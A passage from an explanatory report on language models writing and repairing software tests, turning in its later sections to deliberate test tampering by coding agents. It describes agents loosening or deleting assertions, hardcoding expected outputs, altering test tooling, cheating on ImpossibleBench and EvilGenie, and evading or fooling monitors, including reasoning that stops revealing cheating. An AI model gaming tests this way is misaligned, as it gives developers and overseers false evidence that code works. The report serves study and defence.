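Huang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from adding a description to faulty code. With 11 older models, it raised detection from 53% to 75% on one set of tasks, from 39% to 60% on another and from 34% to 55% on a third. They chose faulty solutions at random instead of taking the hardest ones. This may explain much of the difference, because obvious faults are easier to recognise by comparing the code with its description. In both studies, the description alone worked better than the description with faulty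 code.

Good documentation can serve the same purpose. *Doc2OracLL* (2024) reports that test oracles based on Java documentation comments detected real faults better than oracles based on the code. In *Generating executable oracles to check conformance of client code* (2024), Shan and colleagues found that 423 of 428 oracles (98.8%) generated from the documentation of five core Java types were correct. That result is close to a best case, because few projects document their code as thoroughly as Java's standard library.

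Ordinary requirements give more mixed results. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, wrote plain-language requirements for ten real Java bugs and gave them to five models without the code. The models' oracles agreed with the intended behaviour in 66% to 89% of cases on average, depending on the model. All five models handled one bug perfectly, and all failed on another. The researchers wrote the requirements after seeing how developers had fixed the bugs, so each requirement described the behaviour that the faulty code got wrong. A requirement written before the bug was known might not mention that behaviour.

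Generating tests from bug reports has a similar limitation. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests detected 20 of 29 real Python faults after the model had seen a description of each bug and the patch that fixed it. The projects' existing tests detected 5. This is good evidence that models can write tests to stop a known bug from returning, but little evidence that they can find an unknown one.

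The source of the expected results also has to be independent of the code. If an agent writes a pull request's description after writing the code, it may describe a fault as intended behavior. Even a correct requirement does not guarantee a correct test. Hamidi and colleagues found only a small benefit from descriptions and conclude that people still need to check the expected results.

A test with the right expected result fails on faulty code, so the generator has to report failing tests instead of discarding them. Someone then has to sort the real faults from the mistaken tests. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, of the tests that still failed after the model's revisions, only 11% to 14% revealed the injected fault, and the rest also failed on the correct code. Where most pull requests have no such fault, an even larger share of the failures would be false alarms.

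## Repairing failing tests

Repairing a test means editing a failing check, which may be the only thing keeping a change from passing the gate. The failure can be a false alarm caused by an intended change to the program, or it can reveal a fault that the gate exists to catch.

### What a repair has to preserve

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, define test repair in terms of two versions of a program, *V* before a change and *V′* after it. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2020 coverage simulations.) A test *T* passes on *V* but fails on *V′*. Repairing it means writing a new version, *T′*, that meets two conditions:

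1. *T′* passes on *V′*.
2. *T′* keeps the purpose of *T*.

Running the new test checks only the first condition. A test that has lost its purpose passes just as easily, and often more easily.

Suppose the online shop raises its discount cap from 40 to 50 dollars. In `test_half`, a 200-dollar order with the code `HALF` now costs 150 dollars, so the assertion `price == 160` fails. At least four edits would make the suite pass. The table shows whether, after each edit, the suite would catch two later mistakes in the line that applies the cap.

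| Edit to `test_half` | Line coverage | Cap set to 60 (price 140) | Cap set to 0 (price 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the assertion to `price == 150` | 90% | Caught | Caught |
| Change it to `price < 200` | 90% | Missed | Caught |
| Delete the assertion | 90% | Missed | Missed |
| Delete the test | 80% | Missed | Missed |

All four pass a gate set at 80%, but only the first keeps the purpose of the test.

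Repair tools rely heavily on the first condition because it is easy to automate. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes a Google system in which a model has up to 30 minutes to fix a test failure. The model can edit and delete files, and the system rebuilds the code and reruns the tests before showing a fix to a developer. The rerun screens out fixes that still fail, but it would miss a loosened assertion, which the system's later filters or the developer would have to catch.

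### Outdated test, faulty code or flaky test

A test can fail after a change because the test is outdated, the new code is wrong, or the test is flaky. Each cause requires a different response, and several kinds of evidence help distinguish them.

| Evidence | Outdated test | Faulty code | Flaky test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same code | Fails every time | Usually fails every time | Sometimes passes |
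| Run on the old code | Passes | Passes, if the fault is new | Sometimes fails |
| Does the test run the changed code? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What the requirement says | Agrees with the new behaviour | Agrees with the old test | Does not settle it |

The first three rows can show that the change caused the failure, but only the last row shows whether the test is outdated or the code is faulty.

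The usual way to confirm that a test is flaky is to rerun it, but rare failures can take many reruns to appear. In *FlakyGuard*, Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025) ran 1,115 reported flaky tests at Uber 1,000 times each and could not reproduce the failure for 28% of them. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 times in a row (0.999^1000).

Haroon and colleagues used the second and third rows to sort failing model-generated tests. They attributed a failure to the test if it also failed on the original program, and to the change if the test passed there and ran the changed line.

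The type of failure also matters. *MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 571 outdated tests from 10 Java projects. Of these, 401 no longer compiled with the new code and 155 compiled but failed. The other 15 still passed but covered less of the method they targeted or killed fewer of its mutants. A compilation error usually means that a method has a new name or different parameters, and is little evidence of whether the program behaves correctly. A failed assertion is more ambiguous, because the program has produced a result that somebody once considered wrong.

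The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the code change is legitimate. Chen and colleagues describe a commit to the database Apache Druid that altered 18 methods and broke a test. The test called two of those methods directly, but the failure came from a class further down the call chain, which had begun to store a reference to an event instead of a copy.

Language models can be good at finding why a test failed. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) reports that the tool Auto-Diagnose found the root cause of 64 out of 71 failures in integration tests, which run several components together. In the other seven cases, the test system had failed to save the relevant logs. However, knowing the root cause does not determine whether the code or the test needs fixing. For example, a log can show that the shop charged 140 dollars when the test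 expected 160, but not which price was intended.

Some repair tools assume that the code is right when a test fails. *Unit Test Update through LLM-Driven Context Collection and Error-Type-Aware Refinement* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes TestUpdater. When an assertion fails, this tool gives a model the assertion and its expected and actual values, and asks for a repaired test. Tian and colleagues' MuMuTestUp also revises failed assertions to match the new behaviour.

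Suppose the programmer means to raise the shop's cap to 50 dollars but types 60. `test_half` then fails with "expected 160, got 140". A repair tool that treats the code as correct will change the assertion to `price == 140`, which makes it a fault-enforcing test.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect production code may cause a failure, and they rely on reviewers to notice. Reviewers may miss it, since a changed number in an assertion looks the same in a pull request whether it is right or wrong. Outdated tests are not the most common cause, either. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which broken tests accounted for only about a fifth of failures.

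### What each repair does to coverage and detection

The following table classifies repairs by their effect on the test.

| Repair | Coverage | Fault detection |
|---|---|---|
| Update the expected value | Same, or higher if the failed assertion had cut the test short | Kept if the new value is right, but a wrong value enforces a fault |
| Update a call | Restores what the broken test used to cover | Kept if the new call exercises the same behaviour |
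| Loosen an assertion | Same, or higher if the failed assertion had cut the test short | Usually falls |
| Remove a statement | Usually the same for an assertion, but can fall for a call | Usually falls |
| Delete the test | Falls only by the lines that no other test runs | Loses the faults that only this test caught |
| Retry the test when it fails | Same | Falls for intermittent faults |
| Add a delay | Same | Usually kept, but the test may miss code that responds too slowly |

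Updating a call can leave new behaviour untested. If a test still fails after two repair attempts, TestUpdater asks the model for a "basic answer" that adds no new checks and may fill new parameters with default values. Suppose the shop adds an `is_member` parameter to `price_to_pay` so that members get an extra discount. Passing `False` in every existing test gets them all running again with the same checks as before, but no test covers the members' discount.

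In one experiment, the 169 tests that TestUpdater repaired successfully averaged 80.2% line coverage, compared with 80.1% for the developers' own updates. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many faults either set of tests detected.

Loosening an assertion can be the right repair when the original test checks for something the program isn't meant to guarantee. For example, many programming languages have collections with no fixed order, so a test that checks for items in one particular order may fail at random. Comparing the contents while ignoring the order removes the false alarm without accepting any wrong result. But if customers rely on the order, the same edit hides a fault.

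Retries don't stop a test from catching a fault that makes it fail on every run, but they can hide an intermittent one. Suppose a real fault makes a test fail in 20% of runs. With a single run, the gate has a 20% chance of blocking the change. If the gate allows up to three tries and accepts any pass, it blocks the change only when all three fail, and the chance falls to 0.8% (0.2³).

### Two repairs that lost their purpose

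Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with two repairs by ReAccept, an earlier tool that updates tests with a language model. The first involves Wikidata Toolkit, a Java library for working with Wikidata's database. A test checked that the library returned the right identifier for properties that contain text. A pull request changed the identifier, so the test needed a new expected value. In simplified form, the versions were:

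```java
// Before the change
assertEquals(register.setPropertyType(property, value), OLD_TEXT_TYPE);

// Repaired by ReAccept
register.setPropertyType(property, value);

// Repaired by MuMuTestUp
assertEquals(NEW_TEXT_TYPE, register.setPropertyType(property, value));
```

ReAccept dropped the expected value and added a comment that the test might need further assertions. (The paper's listing still shows an `assertEquals` with one argument, which would not normally compile, but according to the text, the tool removed the assertion logic entirely.) The repaired test calls the same method with the same inputs, so it covers the same code, but it would accept any identifier, including the old one.

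The second case comes from Sniffy, a Java tool for monitoring database queries. A test made six checks on a setting that controls whether Sniffy adds HTML to web pages. The last check turned the setting off and confirmed that it was off. A pull request replaced the method `setInjectHtml` with `setInjectHtmlEnabled`, so the test no longer compiled. MuMuTestUp updated the name, but ReAccept deleted the call, so the test no longer checked whether the method could turn the setting off.

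Here coverage could fall, because the test no longer runs the replacement method. But a method that changes a setting is often only a line or two long, and Sniffy has about 17,000 lines of code, so the loss would barely change the figure that an overall coverage gate checks. Diff coverage would fall more, because the renamed method is part of the change, but only if no other test calls that method.

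### Using surviving mutants to guide repairs

Tian and colleagues designed MuMuTestUp to keep working after a test passes. It uses several language-model agents in a loop:

1. Select the code changes, helper methods and variables that matter for the test.
2. Update the test with as few edits as possible.
3. Run the test. If it passes, measure coverage and the mutation score for the method that the test targets.
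4. Write instructions for the next attempt. An error calls for a fix, an uncovered line or branch for a new input, and a surviving mutant for a stronger assertion.
5. Repeat for up to four rounds and keep the best version.

Models sometimes refer to methods that don't exist. When that happens, another agent searches the project for methods with a similar meaning.

The next table shows the results on the 571 outdated tests with GPT-4.1. Coverage and mutation scores are averages over the tests that passed.

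| Method | Tests that passed | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 48.9% | 86.9% | 51.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAccept | 62.2% | 82.8% | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| TestUpdater | 56.2% | 84.4% | 52.8% | 62.1% |
| MuMuTestUp without mutation feedback | 76.7% | 89.5% | 66.9% | 65.9% |
| MuMuTestUp | 78.3% | 88.9% | 63.4% | 72.4% |

MuMuTestUp beat TestUpdater, the best of the earlier tools on all three measures of test quality, by 4.5 percentage points in line coverage and 10.3 points in mutation score. The paper's headline figures of 5.33% and 16.66% are relative improvements. With another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the leads were 2.5 and 11.5 points. A team comparing the tools by line coverage alone would have seen only a small part of the difference.

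Branch coverage did show the difference between the tools, with a lead of 10.5 points. But when Tian and colleagues removed the mutation feedback from MuMuTestUp, line coverage rose by 0.6 points and branch coverage by 3.5, while the mutation score fell by 6.5. They suggest that without instructions about mutants, the model could concentrate on reaching more code. A gate on either kind of coverage would have favored the version that detected fewer faults.

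The tools repaired different sets of tests, which could distort the averages. But on tests that both MuMuTestUp and a rival repaired, its relative lead in mutation score over the strongest rival was even larger, at about 26%. Its lead in line coverage was 5%. More seriously, MuMuTestUp works directly to raise the mutation score, so the score probably makes it look better than it is. Mutation testing also doesn't check whether the new expected values are right. The extra feedback cost about 6 cents per test with GPT-4.1, compared with 1 to 2 cents for the earlier tools, and roughly doubled the running time.

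Coverage also improved more than fault detection in *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,539 tasks in which a model had to create, repair or update a test file in Python, Java or Go. Unlike most repair benchmarks, it includes tests that already pass. In about 31% of the repair tasks, assertions or other checks had been removed, and the model had to restore them.

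GPT-5 did best, with a pass rate of 42% after up to three attempts. On average it raised line coverage by 20.8 points and the mutation score by 11.7. The gap between the two gains was widest, in relative terms, in Python, where coverage rose by 9.2 points and the mutation score by only 0.5. These averages include all three kinds of task, so they don't isolate repair. The models also saw only the test file and the code it tested. The mutation data need some caution because Bruches and colleagues give an average starting score of 17.8% for the whole benchmark, which cannot be right when the average for each of the three languages is higher.

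### How often repairs weaken tests

Chen and colleagues have the best estimate of how often a model's repair weakens a test. They collected 500 broken tests from commits made to 15 popular Java projects between May 2024 and April 2026. They included a test only if the original version passed on the old code and failed on the new code, and the developers' updated version passed on the new code.

The code change was therefore always one that the developers had accepted, and a proper repair always existed. The researchers never gave a model a test that had failed because of a bug in the code. In everyday use, some failures come from bugs, and an agent that is allowed to edit only the test can then pass the gate only by weakening the test or making it enforce the bug.

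The models did much better when given good evidence about the failure. With only the failure log, GPT-5.4 produced a passing test in 31% of cases. Adding the changed source files raised this to 64%, and adding related unchanged code raised it to 69%.

Codex repaired 12 of 27 hard cases when it had to search the project by itself, and 20 when it was given the log, the changes and the related code. This evidence also affected which part of the test it edited. In a case from the database Apache IoTDB, the change had altered how a test must set up two objects. Without the extra evidence, Codex wrongly concluded that the program's results had changed and rewrote the assertions that checked them. With it, Codex fixed the setup and left the assertions alone.

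Across all their experiments, Chen and colleagues generated 92,054 repairs. They used GPT-5.4 to look for weakened tests by comparing each repair with the developers' version, then checked a random sample of 383 by hand. The model and the human reviewer agreed on 375 of 382 repairs. Of those 375, seven (1.87%) had weakened the oracle. Sampling error alone allows for a true rate between about 0.9% and 3.8%.

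The sample almost certainly includes repairs that did not pass, because the total of 92,054 appears to count every attempt. Most of the experiments used all 500 cases, while Codex attempted 27 cases twice, and 184 × 500 + 2 × 27 is exactly 92,054. In experiments with a single attempt per case, between 18% and 72% of the repairs passed.

A gate already blocks repairs that fail, so the rate of weakened tests among passing repairs matters more. That rate may well be above the 1.87% found across all sampled repairs, because weakening a test makes it more likely to pass. If half the sampled repairs passed and all seven weakened tests were among them, the rate would be about 3.7%. The check covered only obvious weakening, such as a missing assertion, and Chen and colleagues note that it could miss subtler departures from what the developers intended.

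Even a low rate can add up if a test needs repeated repairs. If each repair has a probability *p* of weakening the test, the probability that at least one of *n* repairs does so is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 1.87%, the probability is about 17% after ten repairs. With *p* = 3.7%, it is about 31%.

The calculation assumes that every repair carries the same risk, that repairs are independent, that the team accepts all of them and that nobody restores a lost assertion. Each assumption is probably wrong in practice. Some tests are harder to repair than others, so weakening is likely to cluster in those, leaving the typical test at less risk. Reviewers will catch some bad repairs, and few tests may need ten repairs. An estimate for the whole suite is simpler and doesn't assume independence. At a rate of 1.87%, a team that accepts 1,000 repairs can expect about 19 weakened tests.

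The rate also depends on the task. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that wrote and repaired user interface tests. The system got one group of 34 tests to pass after five rounds of repair, but only by replacing the JavaScript check `toBe`, which accepts one exact value, with `toBeTruthy`, which accepts almost anything except zero, `false` and empty values. In another group, it deleted a test case. The paper attributes these failures partly to the lack of a reference for correct behaviour, since the right result on a screen often depends on what the business wants.

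### Repairing flaky tests

An agent repairing a flaky test has an unusual incentive, because its goal is to stop the test from failing at all. FlakyGuard, which Li and colleagues built for Uber, first reruns a test until it fails. It records which functions ran, then uses a model to choose the relevant ones and propose a fix. The new version must pass as many runs as the tool used to reproduce the failure, normally 1,000.

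Over six months, the tool produced these results:

| Stage | Tests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,115 | |
| Failure reproduced | 798 | 71.6% |
| Passing fix produced | 380 | 47.6% |
| Fix accepted by developers | 197 | 51.8% |

Nearly half of the fixes that passed validation did not get into the code. Sometimes developers had already fixed the test themselves or disliked the style of the fix. A major reason was that the model produced an easy fix where developers wanted a proper one. A handful of fixes removed assertions or added irrelevant ones.

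Li and colleagues give an example in which a program updates some information in a background task. The test uses a mock to check that the update happens, but the test sometimes finishes before the update and fails. When the model was given only the test, it changed the mock to allow the update "at most once". This stopped the false failures, but the test would then have passed even if a programmer had removed the update, because "at most once" includes never. When the model was also given the production code, it made the test wait for the background task to finish and kept the original check.

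Both versions pass the validation runs and execute much the same code. Even 1,000 passing runs would not show which one still detects a missing update. If anything, the weaker version is more likely to pass repeated runs, since it has fewer ways to fail. Developers told the researchers that they did not want fixes like the relaxed mock, which is good evidence that human review can work here. But those developers received each fix as a separate proposal with an explanation of the cause. A similar edit inside a large pull request would be easier to overlook.

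FlakyGuard also tells the model to edit only the test. This keeps a repair from altering the product, but an intermittent failure can come from the production code, for example when two tasks update the same record at once. Editing the test cannot fix such a fault, though relaxing a check or adding a delay may hide it.

### Tests that need updating but still pass

Agents usually learn which tests need repair by running them. This misses stale tests, which still pass after a change but no longer check the changed behaviour properly.

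*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents find all the tests a change affects. Each of its 314 tasks gives an agent a Java project in which the production code has changed but the tests have not. The agent has to update failing and stale tests and add missing ones. The researchers compare its choices with the developers' own edits.

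They score these choices with F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's edits that match the developers') and recall (the share of the developers' edits that the agent matches):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Seven combinations of agent and model scored between 45.7% and 49.4% overall. They averaged about 60% on failing tests, 53% on missing tests and 36% on stale tests.

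Stale tests are hard to find because they can still pass. A change to jsoup, a Java library for processing HTML, altered where the library inserts line breaks, and three tests failed. A fourth test, `unwrap`, still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text. The developer rewrote it to compare the formatted text. Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode all repaired the three failing tests, but none updated `unwrap`.

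Codex repeatedly ran tests, found failures and fixed them. It discovered two of the three failing tests only when it ran the full suite. It stopped once every test passed and the changed code had adequate coverage, although the instructions had warned that passing tests were not enough. A stale test can meet both conditions because it runs the changed code and passes.

Tracing dependencies finds more stale tests than the agents do, but it produces too many false alarms. A simple tool that flagged every test directly linked to the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, while the agents found 42% on average. However, only 1.6% of the tests the tool flagged were ones that the developers had updated as stale.

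Agents also edit tests that may not need it. In tasks where the developers had changed or added one test, the agents altered about 3.6 on average. Each unnecessary edit could weaken a working test.

The scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because Shang and colleagues treat the developers' edits as the only right answer. A developer may also have edited a passing test for reasons mostly unrelated to the change. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and newer ones may do better. But all seven combinations struggled most with stale tests, which suggests that the cause is the missing failure signal rather than a weakness of one model.

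Loosened repairs make this problem worse over time. If an agent changes `test_half` to check only that `price < 200`, the test will still pass the next time somebody changes the cap, whether on purpose or by mistake. The exact assertion would have failed, and someone could have investigated. With the loosened test, the line that applies the cap still counts as covered.

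## Deliberate test tampering

Test tampering means altering tests or their settings to get a pass without meeting the requirement. It is deliberate if the agent had the information to see that the pass was not legitimate and went ahead anyway. A repair can also weaken a test through an honest mistake.

### Evidence of intent

In the earlier example of the mistyped discount cap, a repair changed the expected price in `test_half` to 140 dollars to match the faulty code. This was a mistaken repair if the agent assumed that the new code was right, but tampering if it had worked out that the price should be 150 dollars and wrote 140 to get a pass. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the edit to tell which happened.

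An explicit instruction can provide some evidence that tampering was deliberate. If the task forbids changing tests, any change to a test breaks a rule, but the agent may still believe it is helping. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told not to modify the tests. The model reversed an assertion anyway and added a comment explaining why the original was wrong. The researchers had planted the wrong assertion, so the edit broke the rule and also corrected the test.

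The agent's recorded reasoning, when candid, is more direct evidence of intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The absence of such information is therefore weaker evidence of innocent intent than it used to be.

The third kind of evidence comes from several experiments that use tasks an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. A pass shows that the agent broke them, whatever reasoning it gives.

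### What a reviewer can look for

Two teams that train coding agents have published lists of suspicious behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen Team did so in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), and Kim, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft did so in *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding model. The behaviours that involve tests fall into four classes.

| Class | What the change contains | Similar but legitimate | Effect on coverage |
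|---|---|---|---|
| Tests edited | A removed or loosened assertion, or a replaced file of expected output | A new expected value for a changed requirement | Usually none |
| Tests disabled | A skip marker on an existing test | Skipping a test that needs missing hardware | None, or a fall |
| Outputs matched to visible tests | Production code that treats a test's sample inputs or expected text as special cases | A special case that the requirement contains | Can rise |
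| Test tooling altered | Changes to test selection, retries, timeouts or test-runner settings | Changes to how results are displayed | Depends on the setting |

Writing code to match a test's expected output doesn't change the test, so it isn't strictly tampering, but benchmarks count it as cheating because a pass is just as weak as evidence that the code works. Coverage gates handle this class worst. Suppose an agent breaks the shop's discount cap, then adds a branch that returns the right price for the one order in `test_half`. That test runs the new branch and passes. Diff coverage for the branch is 100%, but other customers whose discount should be capped pay the wrong price. A reviewer who looks only at the test files would miss the added branch.

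Kim and colleagues distinguish weakened tests from those an agent has properly adapted by asking whether the correct fix makes the new assertion true. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the correct fix removed an error that the old test expected, so an agent that replaced this expectation with the new result had adapted the test. The rule works well on a benchmark, where the correct fix is known, but the reviewer of an ordinary pull request has to rely on the requirement. Even on the benchmark, about five judgements were close calls, because the agent's new assertion was as strict as the old one but matched the agent's own wrong fix.

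Of Kim and colleagues' 17 categories, 11 can lead to a verdict of cheating. Most of the others only select cases for review or record misleading reports, such as a claim that tests passed when no passing run appears. One reporting category covers new tests that cannot fail. For example, an agent working on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, asserted that every threshold was at most 1 *or* at least 0, which is true of any number. The agent probably meant "and", and Kim and colleagues accept that such a test may be an honest mistake.

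Their categories also distinguish edits that can affect the result from edits that can't. The benchmark discards an agent's changes to the tests it uses for grading and restores its own versions, so weakening those tests doesn't change the result. CI normally runs the test files in the pull request, including the agent's edits, unless the team has protected them.

### How training can reward tampering

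Many coding agents learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score is often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. If the agent can change those tests, it can make them pass without solving the task and get the same score as a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

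The method in FrogNano shows how strong the effect could be. It compares each attempt with the others on the same task, in groups of eight:

*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

A positive advantage makes the attempt's behaviour more likely, and a negative one less likely. The next table shows worked examples for two invented groups, ignoring FrogNano's adjustments for length.

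| Results of eight attempts | Advantage of the tampered pass | Advantage of an honest pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest passes, 1 tampered pass, 5 failures | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 1 tampered pass, 7 failures | 2.6 | – | −0.4 |

Tampering gets the same reinforcement as honest work on the task that the model can sometimes solve. It gets twice that reinforcement on the task that the model can't solve, where training also penalizes the seven honest failures. Training on tasks that are too hard could therefore teach tampering fastest.

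The Qwen Team used an automated review to measure how often one of its models behaved suspiciously while attempting training tasks. The table shows the four of the seven reviewed behaviours that are most closely related to tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering the test tooling or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
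| Altering tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that altered tests or tooling passed less often than average. The Qwen Team attributes this to precautions it had already taken in the test environment. Agents may also tamper more when they are stuck, in which case the low pass rate partly reflects harder tasks.

These figures count suspicious behaviour but don't prove intent. In the team's own example of altering tests, an agent remembered an instruction to leave the tests alone, then created a separate test file to reproduce a bug. That could contaminate the results, but a careful programmer might do the same.

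The team then trained a model with a monitor that reduced the reward for attempts with suspicious behaviour. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved flagged behaviour fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while unflagged passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Most of the monitor's listed patterns concern looking up the original fix, so the result provides little evidence about test edits. The same monitor also produced the final figures, so the model may partly have learned to do things the monitor misses. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier research that found this effect when a penalty was based on a model's reasoning, where the agents kept cheating but their reasoning no longer revealed it.

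### ImpossibleBench

Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark from 103 short programming problems in LiveCodeBench and 349 real issues from open-source Python projects in SWE-bench. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the written specification, in two versions of each task. For the shop's promise of free delivery from 50 dollars, the two versions might look like this:

| Version | Tests |
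|---|---|
| Original | `delivery_fee(80) == 0` |
| One-off | `delivery_fee(80) == 5` |
| Conflicting | `delivery_fee(80) == 0` and `delivery_fee(80) == 5` |

A function that follows the specification fails both altered versions of the tests. The researchers checked this for the SWE-bench tasks by running the altered tests on the project's original fix and on the unfixed code. They discarded any task in which either one passed.

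Agents had instructions to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. But they could edit the test files, and most could submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. An agent's cheating rate was the share of tasks it passed, so the ideal score was zero.

These results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all those tested. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, and GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

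On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating attempts, while GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and changed the program to recognise them or to interfere with the tests' comparisons. Changing the program is probably worse for a team using a coverage gate, because code written to satisfy a wrong test makes the product wrong, whereas correcting a wrong test can improve the project.

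Instructions had a large effect on the short problems and a small one on the realistic tasks:

| Change (conflicting tasks) | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions, LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
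| Strict instead of loose instructions, SWE-bench | Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

All the instructions forbade editing the tests. The loosest also asked the agent to "pass all tests", but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the short problems when that request was left out. The strictest told the agent to stop if a test was wrong and not to fit the code to it. Giving the agent a formal way to hand the task to a person reduced cheating further on SWE-bench. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, but Opus 4.1's fell much less.

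Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only preserved more of that performance and stopped test edits, but agents could still write code to match the tests. A few agents passed even with the tests hidden, apparently because they had written code that tolerated unexpected tests. A pass by an agent that can see the tests is therefore very strong, but not conclusive, evidence of cheating.

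Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback instead of a single one raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. An agent facing a coverage gate is in a similar loop, since it can push a change, read the failure and try again.

Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to detect cheating from the agents' transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the task was to make the web framework Django use new setting names instead of outdated ones, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and justified this as backward compatibility, which the Claude model monitoring it accepted. Zhong and colleagues could not tell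 whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

### EvilGenie

Most tasks can be passed honestly, so it matters whether agents cheat when they don't have to. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested this on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, a set of test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit all four. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

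To detect cheating, the researchers looked for solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the held-back ones, and for any edits to the test files. They also had language models judge each solution. A person then reviewed the cases flagged as possible cheating.

In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table shows the other 145.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
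|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Wrote test answers into the code | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Used a shortcut that solves only some cases | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Clear cheating was rare, at one to three cases per agent. On the nine flawed problems, Codex wrote test answers into its code in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but cheating was much more common where an honest solution could fail, which agrees with ImpossibleBench.

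Gemini's deletions look like cheating but may have had another cause. It deleted the test script only after writing a correct solution, and Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up temporary files. They classify the deletions as undesirable behaviour but not as reward hacking. In a real project, such a deletion would still remove tests that somebody needs.

The held-back tests missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code's shortcut passed both sets of tests because the test cases varied too little. Honest solutions also occasionally failed a held-back test because they were too slow or missed an unusual input. The model judges did better. GPT-4.1 made no known errors on the 145 problems. However, the researchers did not check every solution that all the methods had passed, and there were only 12 confirmed cases of bad behaviour. The judges may have done much better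 than the monitors on SWE-bench because they had only one short file to read.

### Newer models

Gabor and colleagues also ran later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a simpler agent. They found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that models may now be cheating on harder tasks instead, since a model has less need to cheat on a problem it can solve.

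Anthropic's own tests on impossible coding problems also found cheating. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model cheated 37.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The tasks differ from ImpossibleBench's, so these percentages don't show how much cheating has changed since 2025.

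OpenAI reports larger improvements, but on broader measures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Neither result measures changes to tests separately, and OpenAI warns in the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

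The best independent figures for recent models on impossible tests come from a November 2026 preprint by Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School. The figures vary greatly with the model and with what the agent has seen other agents do.

### Copying a cheat that the system accepted

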